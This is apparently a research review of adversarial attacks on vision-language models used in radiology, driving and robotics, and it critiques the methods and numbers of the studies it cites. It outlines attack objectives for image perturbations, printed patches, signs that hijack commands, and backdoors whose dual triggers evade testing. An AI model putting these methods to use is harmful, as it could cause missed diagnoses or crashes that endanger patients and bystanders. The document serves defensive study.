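Ghosh and colleagues altered 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 for the changes. They list six image types: X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammography and close-up skin images. They attacked two open general models, two medical models (BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two commercial ones. GPT 4.0 compared each model's report on the altered image with its report on the original and scored the change from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores.

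| Target model | M-Attack | Best of five earlier attacks | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

MedFocusLeak scored highest on every model, by 0.05 to 0.10. The article's text describes a larger lead on a second score, which also rewards similarity to the original image. According to the text, MedFocusLeak's 0.408 on GPT-5 nearly doubles the best earlier result of 0.225. The results table lists that earlier result as 0.33, so the real gain is under a quarter. For Gemini, the best earlier result is 0.274 in the text but 0.32 in the table.

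The second score is also calculated inconsistently. Its stated formula is a geometric mean, which would give GPT-5 about 0.64, but the main table gives the product of the two numbers. A later table appears to use the geometric mean, so readers cannot compare the combined scores across tables.

The attention term seems to matter a lot. Removing it lowered the first score from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.39 to 0.30 on MedVLM-R1. All three reduced scores are below M-Attack's in the main comparison. Confining the changes to the background therefore probably weakens an attack, and the attention term more than makes up for the loss. As with Attention Hijacking, these results suggest that the term helps the attacker, but they don't establish whether the target model's own attention moved. Ghosh and colleagues could not inspect attention inside GPT-5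 or Gemini.

The choice of target image also mattered. On Qwen2.5-VL, a version that used only the text half of the target scored 0.62, compared with 0.47 for one that used only the image half. This is consistent with the hidden words causing much of the effect.

### How the judge scores a report

The scores are not error rates, because the judge is instructed to give 0.2 to 0.3 even to a report whose clinical meaning has not changed. An ambiguous or very minor change should get 0.4 to 0.6, and a plausible change to a critical detail should get 0.9 or more. A report that switches to another type of scan or brings in unrelated findings should get 0.1 or less.

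GPT-5's average of 0.48 could arise if half its reports were unchanged and half contained a clear error, or if nearly all of them changed slightly, so it doesn't mean that 48% of the reports were wrong. An attack with no effect should score at least 0.2, so the fact that M-Attack's average on GPT-5 was half its average on InternVL doesn't necessarily mean it succeeded half as often. Gemini's score of 0.27 without the attention term is what a completely failed attack would score.

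A very low score also does not necessarily mean that a model resisted the attack. FOA-Attack averaged 0.07 on GPT-5, well below the score for an unchanged report, probably because it changed GPT-5's report into one with no connection to the scan. A clinician would catch such a report, so the low score is reasonable as a measure of plausible harm.

Comparing each report with the model's own earlier report is also a problem because the earlier report may be wrong. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) found in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* that models misread some scans, including images of rare anatomy, even without an attacker. If an altered image happened to turn a wrong report into a correct one, the judge could count it as a successful attack. The results also lack a control in which each model reads the same unaltered scan twice, which would show how much its reports vary without an attack.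 GPT 4.0 wrote the false findings and judged the outcomes, so its biases may have affected both.

In a smaller test that came closer to measuring misdiagnosis, Ghosh and colleagues asked the models to classify 100 chest X-rays and counted any wrong class as a successful attack. MedFocusLeak succeeded on more than 90% of the X-rays with BioMedLlama-Vision, but that figure could include X-rays the model would have misclassified without an attack.

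Averages over all image types hide large differences. BioMedLlama-Vision scored 0.93 on MRI but 0.29 on mammograms, while GPT-5 stayed between 0.45 and 0.51 on every type. The ultrasound columns for both models carry the unexplained label "(predicted)", so those figures may be estimates.

### Whether a clinician would notice

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 cases of each image type for three attacks. For image quality, a score of 5 meant indistinguishable from the original, and 3 meant noticeable changes that left the image readable. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, M-Attack 3.1 and FOA-Attack 1.5. MedFocusLeak was the least visible, but its score is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that the attack is "sufficiently stealthy to deceive human experts". The interns also knew they were rating attacks. A better test would mix altered and unaltered scans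 and ask practising radiologists to pick out the altered ones.

MedFocusLeak scored 0.85 on the automatic similarity measure, which compares vectors from a medical image encoder. The score is the same for all six image types, which suggests that every table contains the same overall average.

Smaller perturbation budgets make the changes harder to see but also make the attack much less effective. At 8/255, the score was 0.57 on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.34 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 on MedVLM-R1, and the last two are close to the score of an unchanged report. Filtering the image first also weakened the attack. Ghosh and colleagues emphasise that MedFocusLeak still beat M-Attack after filtering, but its score on BioMedLlama-Vision was then only about 0.32, less than half the 0.68 in the main test.

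In one example of the MedFocusLeak attack, a report on a brain MRI mentioned a possible tumour before the attack and described the scan as normal afterwards. The attack does not alter the diagnostic region, so a radiologist who examined the scan could still find the tumour. The danger is greatest where staff act on the report alone, or use it to decide which scans to read first.

This method is harder to use on pathology slides because tissue often fills the whole picture, leaving little background to alter. Ghosh and colleagues expect weaker results there, but their six image types do not include pathology. A lack of background does not hinder an attacker who is willing to alter the tissue. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed noise pattern across the whole image, changing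 each pixel by at most 20 brightness levels. They developed the pattern on a single pathology encoder, and it lowered accuracy on that encoder and six others. On tumour images from a different collection, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points.

The targets were image encoders with a simple classifier attached, so the result applies to vision-language models only to the extent that they use similar encoders. The pattern also does not push the model towards any particular diagnosis, and it had less effect on smooth muscle, whose even texture seems harder to disrupt.

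### Reasoning models

MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, scored lower than the open general models. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models built for reasoning are inherently more resistant. Their data do not establish this, because the models also differ in size, training and image encoder. A private encoder that represents images differently from CLIP would weaken a transfer attack even if the model did no reasoning. MedVLM-R1 might also have scored low because its reports were vague and had few details for an attack to change.

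Other evidence on whether reasoning protects models is mixed. Reasoning did not protect o3 from M-Attack-V2. But the Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* summarises a study in which reasoning models did better on radiology questions with misleading wording. The wording disproportionately affected models without reasoning when the questions included images. A fair test would give one model the same altered scans with its reasoning switched on and off. Developers can also train a reasoning model to resist attacks, as in *SafeMed-R1* (2025), and any gain would then come partly from the training.

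### Other questions and other models

A hospital may use a model to answer several questions about the same scan. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) creates image perturbations that keep working when the question changes. Like CroPA, it trains the perturbation against text that is adjusted to counter it. It also alters the image's frequencies, the wave patterns that add up to form the image and range from gradual shading to fine texture, rather than choosing each pixel's change separately.

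Across three medical models and four sets of medical questions, SPARTA succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline. The baseline's high rate is perhaps more worrying than SPARTA's modest improvement over it. However, medical question sets usually include many yes-or-no questions, which are easier to attack than a full report.

Shiroshima and Takemoto, at the Kyushu Institute of Technology, found that image perturbations worked much better when they had access to the model's weights. With MedGemma's weights, their perturbations succeeded more than 80% of the time. Perturbations prepared on surrogate models, including one encoder trained on biomedical images, succeeded 37% of the time on MedGemma and 44% on GPT-5. Both rates are well above those for the two Claude models.

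The order was different for injected text, which worked best on Claude Opus 4.1 and worst on MedGemma. A hospital that chose MedGemma for its resistance to injection would not have gained a similar advantage against pixel changes. But with only 18 cases, the gap between MedGemma and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

In the MedFocusLeak tests, one medical model had the lowest score of the six, while the other scored well above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results complicate Shiroshima and Takemoto's suggestion that medical training makes a model more resistant.

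### When the model also receives clinical text

Clinical text might protect a model by giving it a second source of evidence. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) concluded that models using both images and text are more resilient than models using only one. They tested classifiers that label a patient's chest X-rays and accompanying text as normal or abnormal, not models that write answers.

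The best version used one classifier for the X-rays, another for the text, and a small final layer to combine their predictions. Without an attack, the combined model had an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100. A projected gradient descent attack on the X-rays, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), reduced the image classifier's score to zero, but the combined model still scored 92.3. When the attack instead replaced words in the text, the text classifier scored 37.3 and the combined model scored 33.0, so adding the X-rays did not help.

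The combined model probably relied almost entirely on the text, because the text came from the radiologist's own report and already included the conclusion. Its resistance to pixel changes is therefore weak evidence about a system that has to interpret a scan before anyone has reported on it. The supposed synonyms were also unrealistic. One altered report contained the phrase "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged", which no clinician would accept.

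This also explains much of the disagreement with the Kyushu study, where MedGemma had to get its answer from the image and white-box pixel changes usually succeeded. Altering the X-rays and the words together lowered the combined model's score to 31.3, more than altering either one did. Guan and colleagues also found that changing both inputs usually did more damage than changing one.

An attacker who controls both the image and the text prompt may be able to choose the error. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) altered chest CT scans and the text prompts for two report-writing models. The changes made the models leave out nodules or lesions, or report ones that did not exist, which could lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary biopsies. This is much finer control than the transfer attacks on everyday photographs achieved. The study measured changes to reports, and no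 clinician acted on them, though it describes the outcome as harmful clinical decisions.

Some medical systems search a database for related evidence before they write a report, and an altered image can also change which evidence they retrieve. In examples from *Medusa* (2025), altered images led such a system to retrieve misleading evidence and then report pneumonia or oedema (excess fluid) on scans with no abnormality. A reviewer who checked the cited evidence might find that it supported the false report.

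### Small changes to the question

The wording of a question can mislead a model even when the scan is unchanged. In *When Minor Edits Matter*, Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) studied wording that a busy clinician might plausibly use, including typing errors, shorthand and vague requests. They used a language model to generate the variants and tested them on multiple-choice questions about ultrasound images. They report that such changes can meaningfully shift the answers of leading medical models. They searched for wording that causes errors, so their success rates would overstate how often ordinary typing errors do so. Still, this kind of failure can happen without an attacker, and a check for altered images would not detect it.

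A hospital that chooses the model whose answers change least when a question is reworded may get one that makes little use of the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that models that seldom changed their answers often gave the same answer when they had only the text, so their consistency came partly from ignoring the image. Models that used the image more could be more sensitive to wording. Suppressing one internal feature reduced answer changes by 31% and made the model rely less on text alone, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. A model can therefore become more consistent without ignoring the scan, but a test that only rewords the question cannot show whether a model's consistency comes from ignoring it.

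## Driving systems and robots

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers the last 10 metres before a crosswalk in 1.2 seconds, so nobody will review a model's answer before the car acts on it. But attacking a car's model is otherwise harder than attacking one in a hospital. An attacker who puts up a poster does not know from what distance and angle, or in what light, a passing camera will record it, whereas one who alters a stored scan knows which pixels the model will receive. The attack also has to work over several frames, because one misread frame may do no harm if the model reads the next one correctly.

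Attackers cope with the changing view by optimising over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\bigl[L(\theta,\, T(x,p),\, q,\, y_{\text{target}})\bigr].$$

Here $p$ is a printable patch, $T(x,p)$ is the scene $x$ with the patch pasted in under a random change of position, angle or brightness, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the command the attacker wants. The patch is limited in size and position, but not by the usual cap on how much each pixel can change, so anyone can see it. The attacker relies on people mistaking it for an advert or clutter.

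### From camera to control

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output movements. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes four stages in NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a driving model of this kind: preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. A language decoder writes out the model's reasoning about the scene, and an action decoder produces a sequence of actions that becomes a trajectory. Control software then turns the trajectory into steering and braking. In simpler designs, the model only returns a command such as "go straight", and ordinary software carries it out.

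If a poster makes the model leave a pedestrian out of its description, lidar or radar could still detect the pedestrian. A separate check could reject the planned path because it crosses occupied space, and an emergency brake could stop the car. Each of these safeguards helps only if it uses information that doesn't come from the model. A check that took its list of objects from the model's description would miss the same pedestrian.

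Such checks are also better at stopping errors that break an obvious rule, such as planning a path through a pedestrian, than errors that don't, such as taking a needless detour or following the wrong car.

### One perturbation for a whole drive

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, introduced ADvLM, which they present as the first attack designed for vision-language models that drive. It looks for a single perturbation $\delta$ that works on every frame and with every wording of the instruction:

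$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{v}\sum_{t}\, \log p\bigl(y^{*} \mid v+\delta,\; t\bigr),$$

where $v$ runs over frames and viewpoints, $t$ over wordings, and $y^{*}$ is the attacker's answer. GPT-4V supplies the wordings, and the method keeps those that preserve the meaning while varying the expression. To choose frames, it starts with the first and repeatedly adds the one whose attention map is least like the average of those already chosen, so that a few frames cover very different views. This step applied only to Dolphins, which takes video. The other two driving models, DriveLM and LMDrive, take single images, so for them the variety came from artificial changes of perspective.

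With access to the model's weights and a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), the ADvLM attack lowered DriveLM's overall score on stored images from 56.6 to 39.6. Ordinary projected gradient descent lowered it to 42.5. On Dolphins, ADvLM lowered the score from 42.6 to 33.0, and projected gradient descent lowered it to 33.6. ADvLM's advantage was clearer when Zhang and colleagues averaged over five wordings of each instruction, but both attacks had less effect on DriveLM. ADvLM lowered its score by 6.6 points instead of 17.0, and projected gradient descent by 1.7 instead of 14.1. A perturbation prepared on Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score by 7.5 points.

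LMDrive drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, where its mistakes affected its later inputs. The ADvLM attack raised its score for collisions with vehicles from 0.83 to 2.95, while projected gradient descent raised it to 1.45. ADvLM also raised its score for collisions with fixed objects from 1.99 to 6.87.

Zhang and colleagues also compared DriveLM's attention maps across wordings and viewpoints. The attack made the maps less consistent, reducing their similarity from 88.7% to 26.7%. This figure does not measure how much attention the important feature lost and, like the displaced heatmaps in earlier attacks, cannot show whether the disruption caused the wrong answers.

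In the last test, Dolphins gave commands to a physical vehicle, which left its route in seven of ten runs under attack and in none of the ten runs without an attack. A warning and braking response followed within half a second in only two of those seven runs. The researchers added the noise digitally to the camera's input, which an attacker could do only by breaking into the car's software, so the test doesn't show whether a poster could have the same effect. All three driving models were research systems.

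### Patches on bus shelters and billboards

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches where a poster could hang in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car had one forward camera. In one scenario, it approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, it drove along a motorway beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

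Each patch was optimised through about 6,000 queries, without gradients. Across Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three open, camera-only research models, the dangerous recommendation appeared in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% at baseline. The attack was strongest between 10 and 25 metres away, where the car has to commit to braking or steering. A successful attack lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames on average, or roughly three seconds with frames half a second apart. A filter that waited for three to five frames to agree would not have stopped it.

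The share of frames in which Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92% to 21%. LeapVAD's share fell less, from 95% to 48%, but LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68% of frames. In at least 16% of frames, it therefore both mentioned a pedestrian (or used a related word such as "crossing") and gave the dangerous recommendation, so restoring the missing object to the description would not have corrected every error.

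These rates are for recommendations, not collisions. The study also did not test an ordinary advert in the same place, so any large, unfamiliar picture might produce some of the effect.

An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses could still succeed. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tests patches made for one of the three models on the other two. These transferred patches produced the attacker's answer in 65% to 79% of frames, compared with 79% to 89% for patches used on the model they were made for. The paper also reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%, which are relative to a patch's success on its own model. Transfer was strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which Fernandez and colleagues attribute to the models' related image encoders.

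Several of the same researchers had earlier argued, in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), that vision-language models fine-tuned for vehicles are inherently more robust to attack than conventional networks when reading signs, centring the car in its lane and detecting vehicles. The two findings are compatible if the older attacks exploit weaknesses that vision-language models lack, while patches optimised against those models exploit new ones.

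### Signs that change a command

A printed sign can also carry words that a model may take as an instruction. *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied signs aimed at drones and cars. A sign with a plain order to proceed did not make GPT-4o drive into a crosswalk full of pedestrians until the word's colours were changed.

CHAI therefore searches over the wording $w$ and the appearance $a$ of a sign together, and scores each candidate on several images $I_i$ of the scene:

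$$\max_{w,\,a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(q,\; I_i \oplus (w,a)) = y_{\text{target}}\bigr].$$

The bracket is 1 when the model $f$ returns the attacker's command and 0 otherwise. Scoring on several images matters because the attacker cannot know the exact camera view. Signs optimised for one image of a landing site worked on that image 84% of the time, but on new images 48% of the time. Signs optimised on several images worked on new images 71% of the time.

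The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model returned the attacker's answer, first without a sign and then with one. The search had not used any of the stored images.

| Task | Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | Stored images | 0 → 71.4 | 21.9 → 52.2 |
| Drone looks for a police car | Stored images | 0 → 91.0 | 15.0 → 66.5 |
| Car chooses a manoeuvre | Stored images | 2.1 → 81.9 | 33.1 → 51.3 |
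| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | Printed sign | 4.3 → 87.8 | 17.4 → 54.3 |
| Small robotic car, sign beside it | Printed sign | 4.3 → 92.5 | 17.4 → 42.1 |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so its attack success rates overstate the attack's effect. GPT-4o may have been more vulnerable because it reads text better. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a bystander might not understand a sign that redirects a vehicle.

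In a drone landing simulated by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When the researchers put a sign on the cluttered roof, the drone went there in 92% of runs. In the printed-sign test, a second robot blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. The researchers scored the model's commands on photographs taken by the robot's camera in varied positions and lighting, so those rates measure how often the model gave a wrong command, not how often the robot crashed. For the comparison without a sign, they also removed the object that carried it, so the comparison doesn't show how a blank sign would have affected the model.

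GPT-4o's explanations in that test mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. A rule against driving into a detected obstacle would have helped, but better object detection would not have.

Neither model is current, and a production car would not normally be controlled by GPT-4o. Drones are closer to real use, since Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial controllers let users connect such models. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog that the security company VicOne demonstrated at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan. The dog made a heart shape when shown a picture of a smiling woman, but threw a punch when a flyer with bold text about combat covered part of the picture. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a physical machine, but VicOne trained the dog's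 model itself and sells protection for robots, so it does not show how often the attack would work on other companies' robots.

### Attacks on models that output actions

OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, turns an image $x$ and an instruction $c$ into a movement command:

$$y = f_{\text{act}}\bigl(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\; \text{tok}(c)\,])\bigr).$$

The image encoder $f_{\text{v}}$, projector $f_{\text{prj}}$ and language model $f_{\text{llm}}$ have the same functions as in other vision-language models, but an action head $f_{\text{act}}$ then outputs commands, for example seven numbers that control a robot's arm and gripper. The model doesn't first produce a written description that a person or a filter could inspect.

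Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed one patch to disrupt many tasks and models. Part of its objective draws attention to the patch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PAD}} = \mathbb E[d_{\text{patch}}] - \lambda\,\mathbb E[(d_{\text{other}})^+] - \mathbb E\bigl[(m-(d_{\text{patch}}-d_{\text{top}}))^+\bigr].$$

The attack maximises this quantity. $d_{\text{patch}}$ is the increase in attention from the most influential words to the patch, compared with the same scene without it. $d_{\text{other}}$ is the increase in attention to everything else, and $d_{\text{top}}$ is the largest increase anywhere outside the patch. The last term is a penalty that applies unless $d_{\text{patch}}$ exceeds $d_{\text{top}}$ by a margin $m$.

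On LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms, a patch prepared on one version of OpenVLA cut the task success of a faster variant, OpenVLA-oft-w, from 98.25% to 5.75%. A patch prepared on a version trained with real-world data cut success to 40.25%. The robot was simulated in both cases. The results table labels the second case "physical", which refers to the training data.

The attention term, which draws attention to the patch, contributed little to the attack. In the second setting, with a related variant, task success was 61.5% under the full attack and 62.5% without that term. It rose to 85.75% without the part that pushes the image's vectors away from their original values. In Attention Hijacking, by contrast, removing the attention penalty ruined transfer to new questions.

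*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these attacks and, unlike most of the others, compares it with a random pattern of the same kind. Liu, Lin and colleagues put a 25-centimetre patch under an object that a simulated robot had to handle. They optimised the patch on a model called FastWAM to change the model's internal vectors as much as possible just before it outputs an action. The patch lowered FastWAM's task success from 95.5% to 32.5%, but the random pattern lowered it to 62.3%, so over half of the drop could be produced without optimising the patch. On LaWAM, which the attacker had not used, the random pattern lowered success only from 99% to 92%, while the optimised patch lowered it to about 37%. Moving the patch under a different object disrupted the handling of that object instead.

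In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) create a patch using only the first part of a robot's run, and report that it significantly lowers task success both in simulation and on real robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to steer a robot towards an action the attacker has chosen, which is more dangerous than making it fail at its task.

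### Ordinary objects as triggers

A backdoored robot behaves normally until its camera picks up the trigger, which can be an everyday object. *BadVLA* (2025) uses a red mug or a visual marker, and reports that these set off the hidden behaviour at a high rate in conditions meant to simulate deployment, while performance on ordinary inputs stayed close to normal. *FlowHijack* (2026) suggests a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch, and creates its poisoned training examples by rendering these into the scene. A patch attack requires someone to place the patch, but a visitor could unknowingly set off a backdoor with a trigger this common.

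An attacker can also make the trigger rarer, and so harder to find by testing. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) activates only when a particular object is in view and the instruction contains a particular phrase. The robot then performs a long, predetermined sequence of movements. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses two triggers, a particular starting pose of the robot and a faint pattern in the image. During training, 58% of the frames in each poisoned run contain both triggers and train the model to fail, while the rest contain only one and train it to behave normally. A tester who tried each trigger separately would find nothing wrong. But the attacker has to add the pattern to every camera frame, which requires access to the robot's software as well as its training data.

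The targets are research models such as SmolVLA. The studies are evidence that these backdoors work, but not that anyone has planted one in a robot on sale.

### What stands beside the model in service

The production systems that makers describe do not let a vision-language model drive alone. Waymo's cars have a second encoder that receives lidar data, so a poster that misled the camera-based vision-language model would not remove a pedestrian from that data. According to Waymo, the layer that checks each trajectory is partly AI but applies fixed limits from physics and traffic law. This layer may not be fully independent, because the decoder that plans the path also generates signals for the check. It could also approve a detour caused by a false warning of a blocked road, since the detour would be legal and safe.

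Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in terms similar to Waymo's vision-language work, but these descriptions don't show which checks run in their cars.

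NVIDIA says Alpamayo runs in the end-to-end half of DRIVE AV, its driving software for carmakers, alongside a safety-certified system for perception and planning. The software also includes emergency braking as a safeguard. DRIVE AV debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as "Level 2++" assistance, which means the driver must keep supervising. According to NVIDIA, the new S-Class also combines end-to-end AI with classical driving software running in parallel.

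Alpamayo is also the tested model closest to one in service, but it was tested with altered text rather than altered images. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupted its text input with scrambled words, odd capitals and wrong characters, as a faulty speech interface might. In simulated drives based on 50 recorded clips, random corruption at each step pushed the car's path significantly further off course in up to 72% of cases, and collisions increased. Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the manoeuvre is safe. A simple rule-based filter on the text substantially reduced the problem. The test covered only the public Alpamayo models, without the classical system that accompanies them in a car.

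Robots often have fewer other sensors to check camera images against. FastWAM receives two camera views, the robot's own joint positions and an instruction, so it has no other sensor that could expose a misleading image. iThome describes a robot already working in a Taiwanese care centre, where it delivers items and talks to patients. The robot is built around a large language model, but it is unclear whether the model also receives its camera images.

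Extra sensors protect best when they fail in different ways, and a second camera may not. Two cameras side by side estimate distance from how far an object shifts between their pictures:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the cameras and $d$ the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means 15 metres. If the object has stripes 10 pixels apart, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure 30 pixels and place the object at 10 metres. Researchers exploited this weakness at a closed site with a real vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the system behind it judged part of the car to be close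 enough to trigger a response such as braking. Ordinary fences can cause the same error.

Lidar does not match two pictures, so it should not make this error. Attackers can also inject false points into lidar data, but to hide a pedestrian from both systems, they would have to cause errors in both at the same place and moment. That should be much harder than putting up a sign.

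## From a wrong answer to a harmful decision

A wrong answer from a vision-language model does no harm until a person or a program acts on it. Suppose an attacker alters a CT scan and the model drafts a report that leaves out a tumour. A radiologist may see the tumour on the scan and correct the draft. If the radiologist signs the draft unchanged, the patient goes untreated, and the mistake may be discovered only when symptoms appear. If software sorts scans by urgency, the scan goes to the back of the queue, and treatment is delayed even if the radiologist reads the scan correctly. In a car or robot, a program usually reviews the output instead of a person, and the action follows immediately.

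False alarms are easier to discover than false all-clears because a report of a tumour that isn't there usually leads to another test, while a false all-clear doesn't. That test will probably expose the error, although the patient may have had a needless biopsy by then.

### Expected harm

The steps from attack to harm can be written as a product:

$$H = N\,p\,s\,r\,C.$$

$N$ is the number of cases, $p$ the chance that an attacker alters any one of them, $s$ the attack success rate, measured as the increase in the chance of a wrong answer, $r$ the chance that review misses the error, and $C$ the average cost of an error that gets through. $C$ is lower if somebody usually discovers such errors in time. Because $s$ is an increase, $H$ is the harm that attacks add to that from the model's ordinary errors, provided that review catches ordinary and attack-caused errors equally often.

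In the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues, injected text raised GPT-4o's miss rate from 22% to 89%, so $s$ is 0.67. Among 100 scans that all show a tumour, the model should miss about 22 without an attack. If an attacker alters one scan, the expected number of misses is 99 × 0.22 + 0.89, or 22.67. The detection rate falls from 78% to 77.3%, and no audit would detect the change, because chance alone typically moves the count by about four from one batch of 100 to the next. But the patient whose scan was altered now has an 89% chance of a missed tumour, four times the original risk. The rates come from 18 cases and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but any average will hide an attack on a single patient in the same way.

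The factors in the formula also depend on each other. An attack that makes the model describe a chest X-ray as a street scene has a high $s$, but $r$ is close to zero because any clinician would reject the report. An attacker who chooses the victims also affects $C$, so multiplying by an average $C$ would understate the harm if the attacker chose patients with fast-growing cancers.

Now suppose that 200 hospitals use the same model and the attacker alters one tumour scan at each. The expected number of extra missed tumours is 134, but each hospital expects only 22.67 misses in its own 100 scans, up from 22. The attack would be easier to detect in pooled data. Across all 20,000 scans, we would normally expect 4,400 misses, with a chance variation of about 59, so someone who collected the data and knew the usual rate precisely might notice another 134.

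Sharing a model also makes the attack less work, since the attacker can refine it on one copy and reuse it everywhere, which raises $p$ at every site. It also correlates the hospitals' outcomes. If each hospital used a different model, an attack that worked at one would probably fail at some of the others, whereas with a single model it may work nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. The expected total could be the same, but the worst case is worse with a single model.

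An attacker who controlled the software that delivers scans to the model could alter all of them. Misses would then rise from 22 to 89 per 100 at every hospital. Staff would probably notice within days, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to alter only a few scans.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Hospitals, and the laws that require human oversight, rely on $r$ being low. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a 2025 study, examined the usual arrangement in clinical use, in which a model drafts the report and a radiologist edits it. Radiologists documented their findings more efficiently, with no loss of clinical quality. The study was not randomised and covered ordinary use, so it does not show how many deliberately caused errors the radiologists would have caught.

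Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's answer over their own evidence, makes $r$ higher than it would be if reviewers judged each case independently of the machine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

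In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real software that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without. Half the scans had at least one false mark. The table shows the results of both experiments, in percent, by the readers' experience.

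| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: correct suggestion → wrong suggestion | Healthy arteries rated "certainly" clear: no mark → false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 → 19.8 | 63.3 → 23.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3 → 24.8 | 60.0 → 46.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 → 45.5 | 63.3 → 63.3 |

The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones. The aneurysm study has a better comparison, reading without AI, but only three readers at each experience level. Both studies suggest that experience protects reviewers, but their results differ on whether it protects them fully.

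A false alarm can also lead to action even when nobody believes it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted. Many readers in the study assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. That assumption would help an attacker who wanted to hide an aneurysm.

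Clinicians often accept an AI system's misses as well as its false alarms. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 US physicians read 750 images with and without software from Sonio, the company that ran the study. The software raised the share of abnormalities the physicians found from 54.2% to 88.5%, but they accepted 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. Some of those misses would have happened without the software, since the physicians working alone missed nearly half of all abnormalities.

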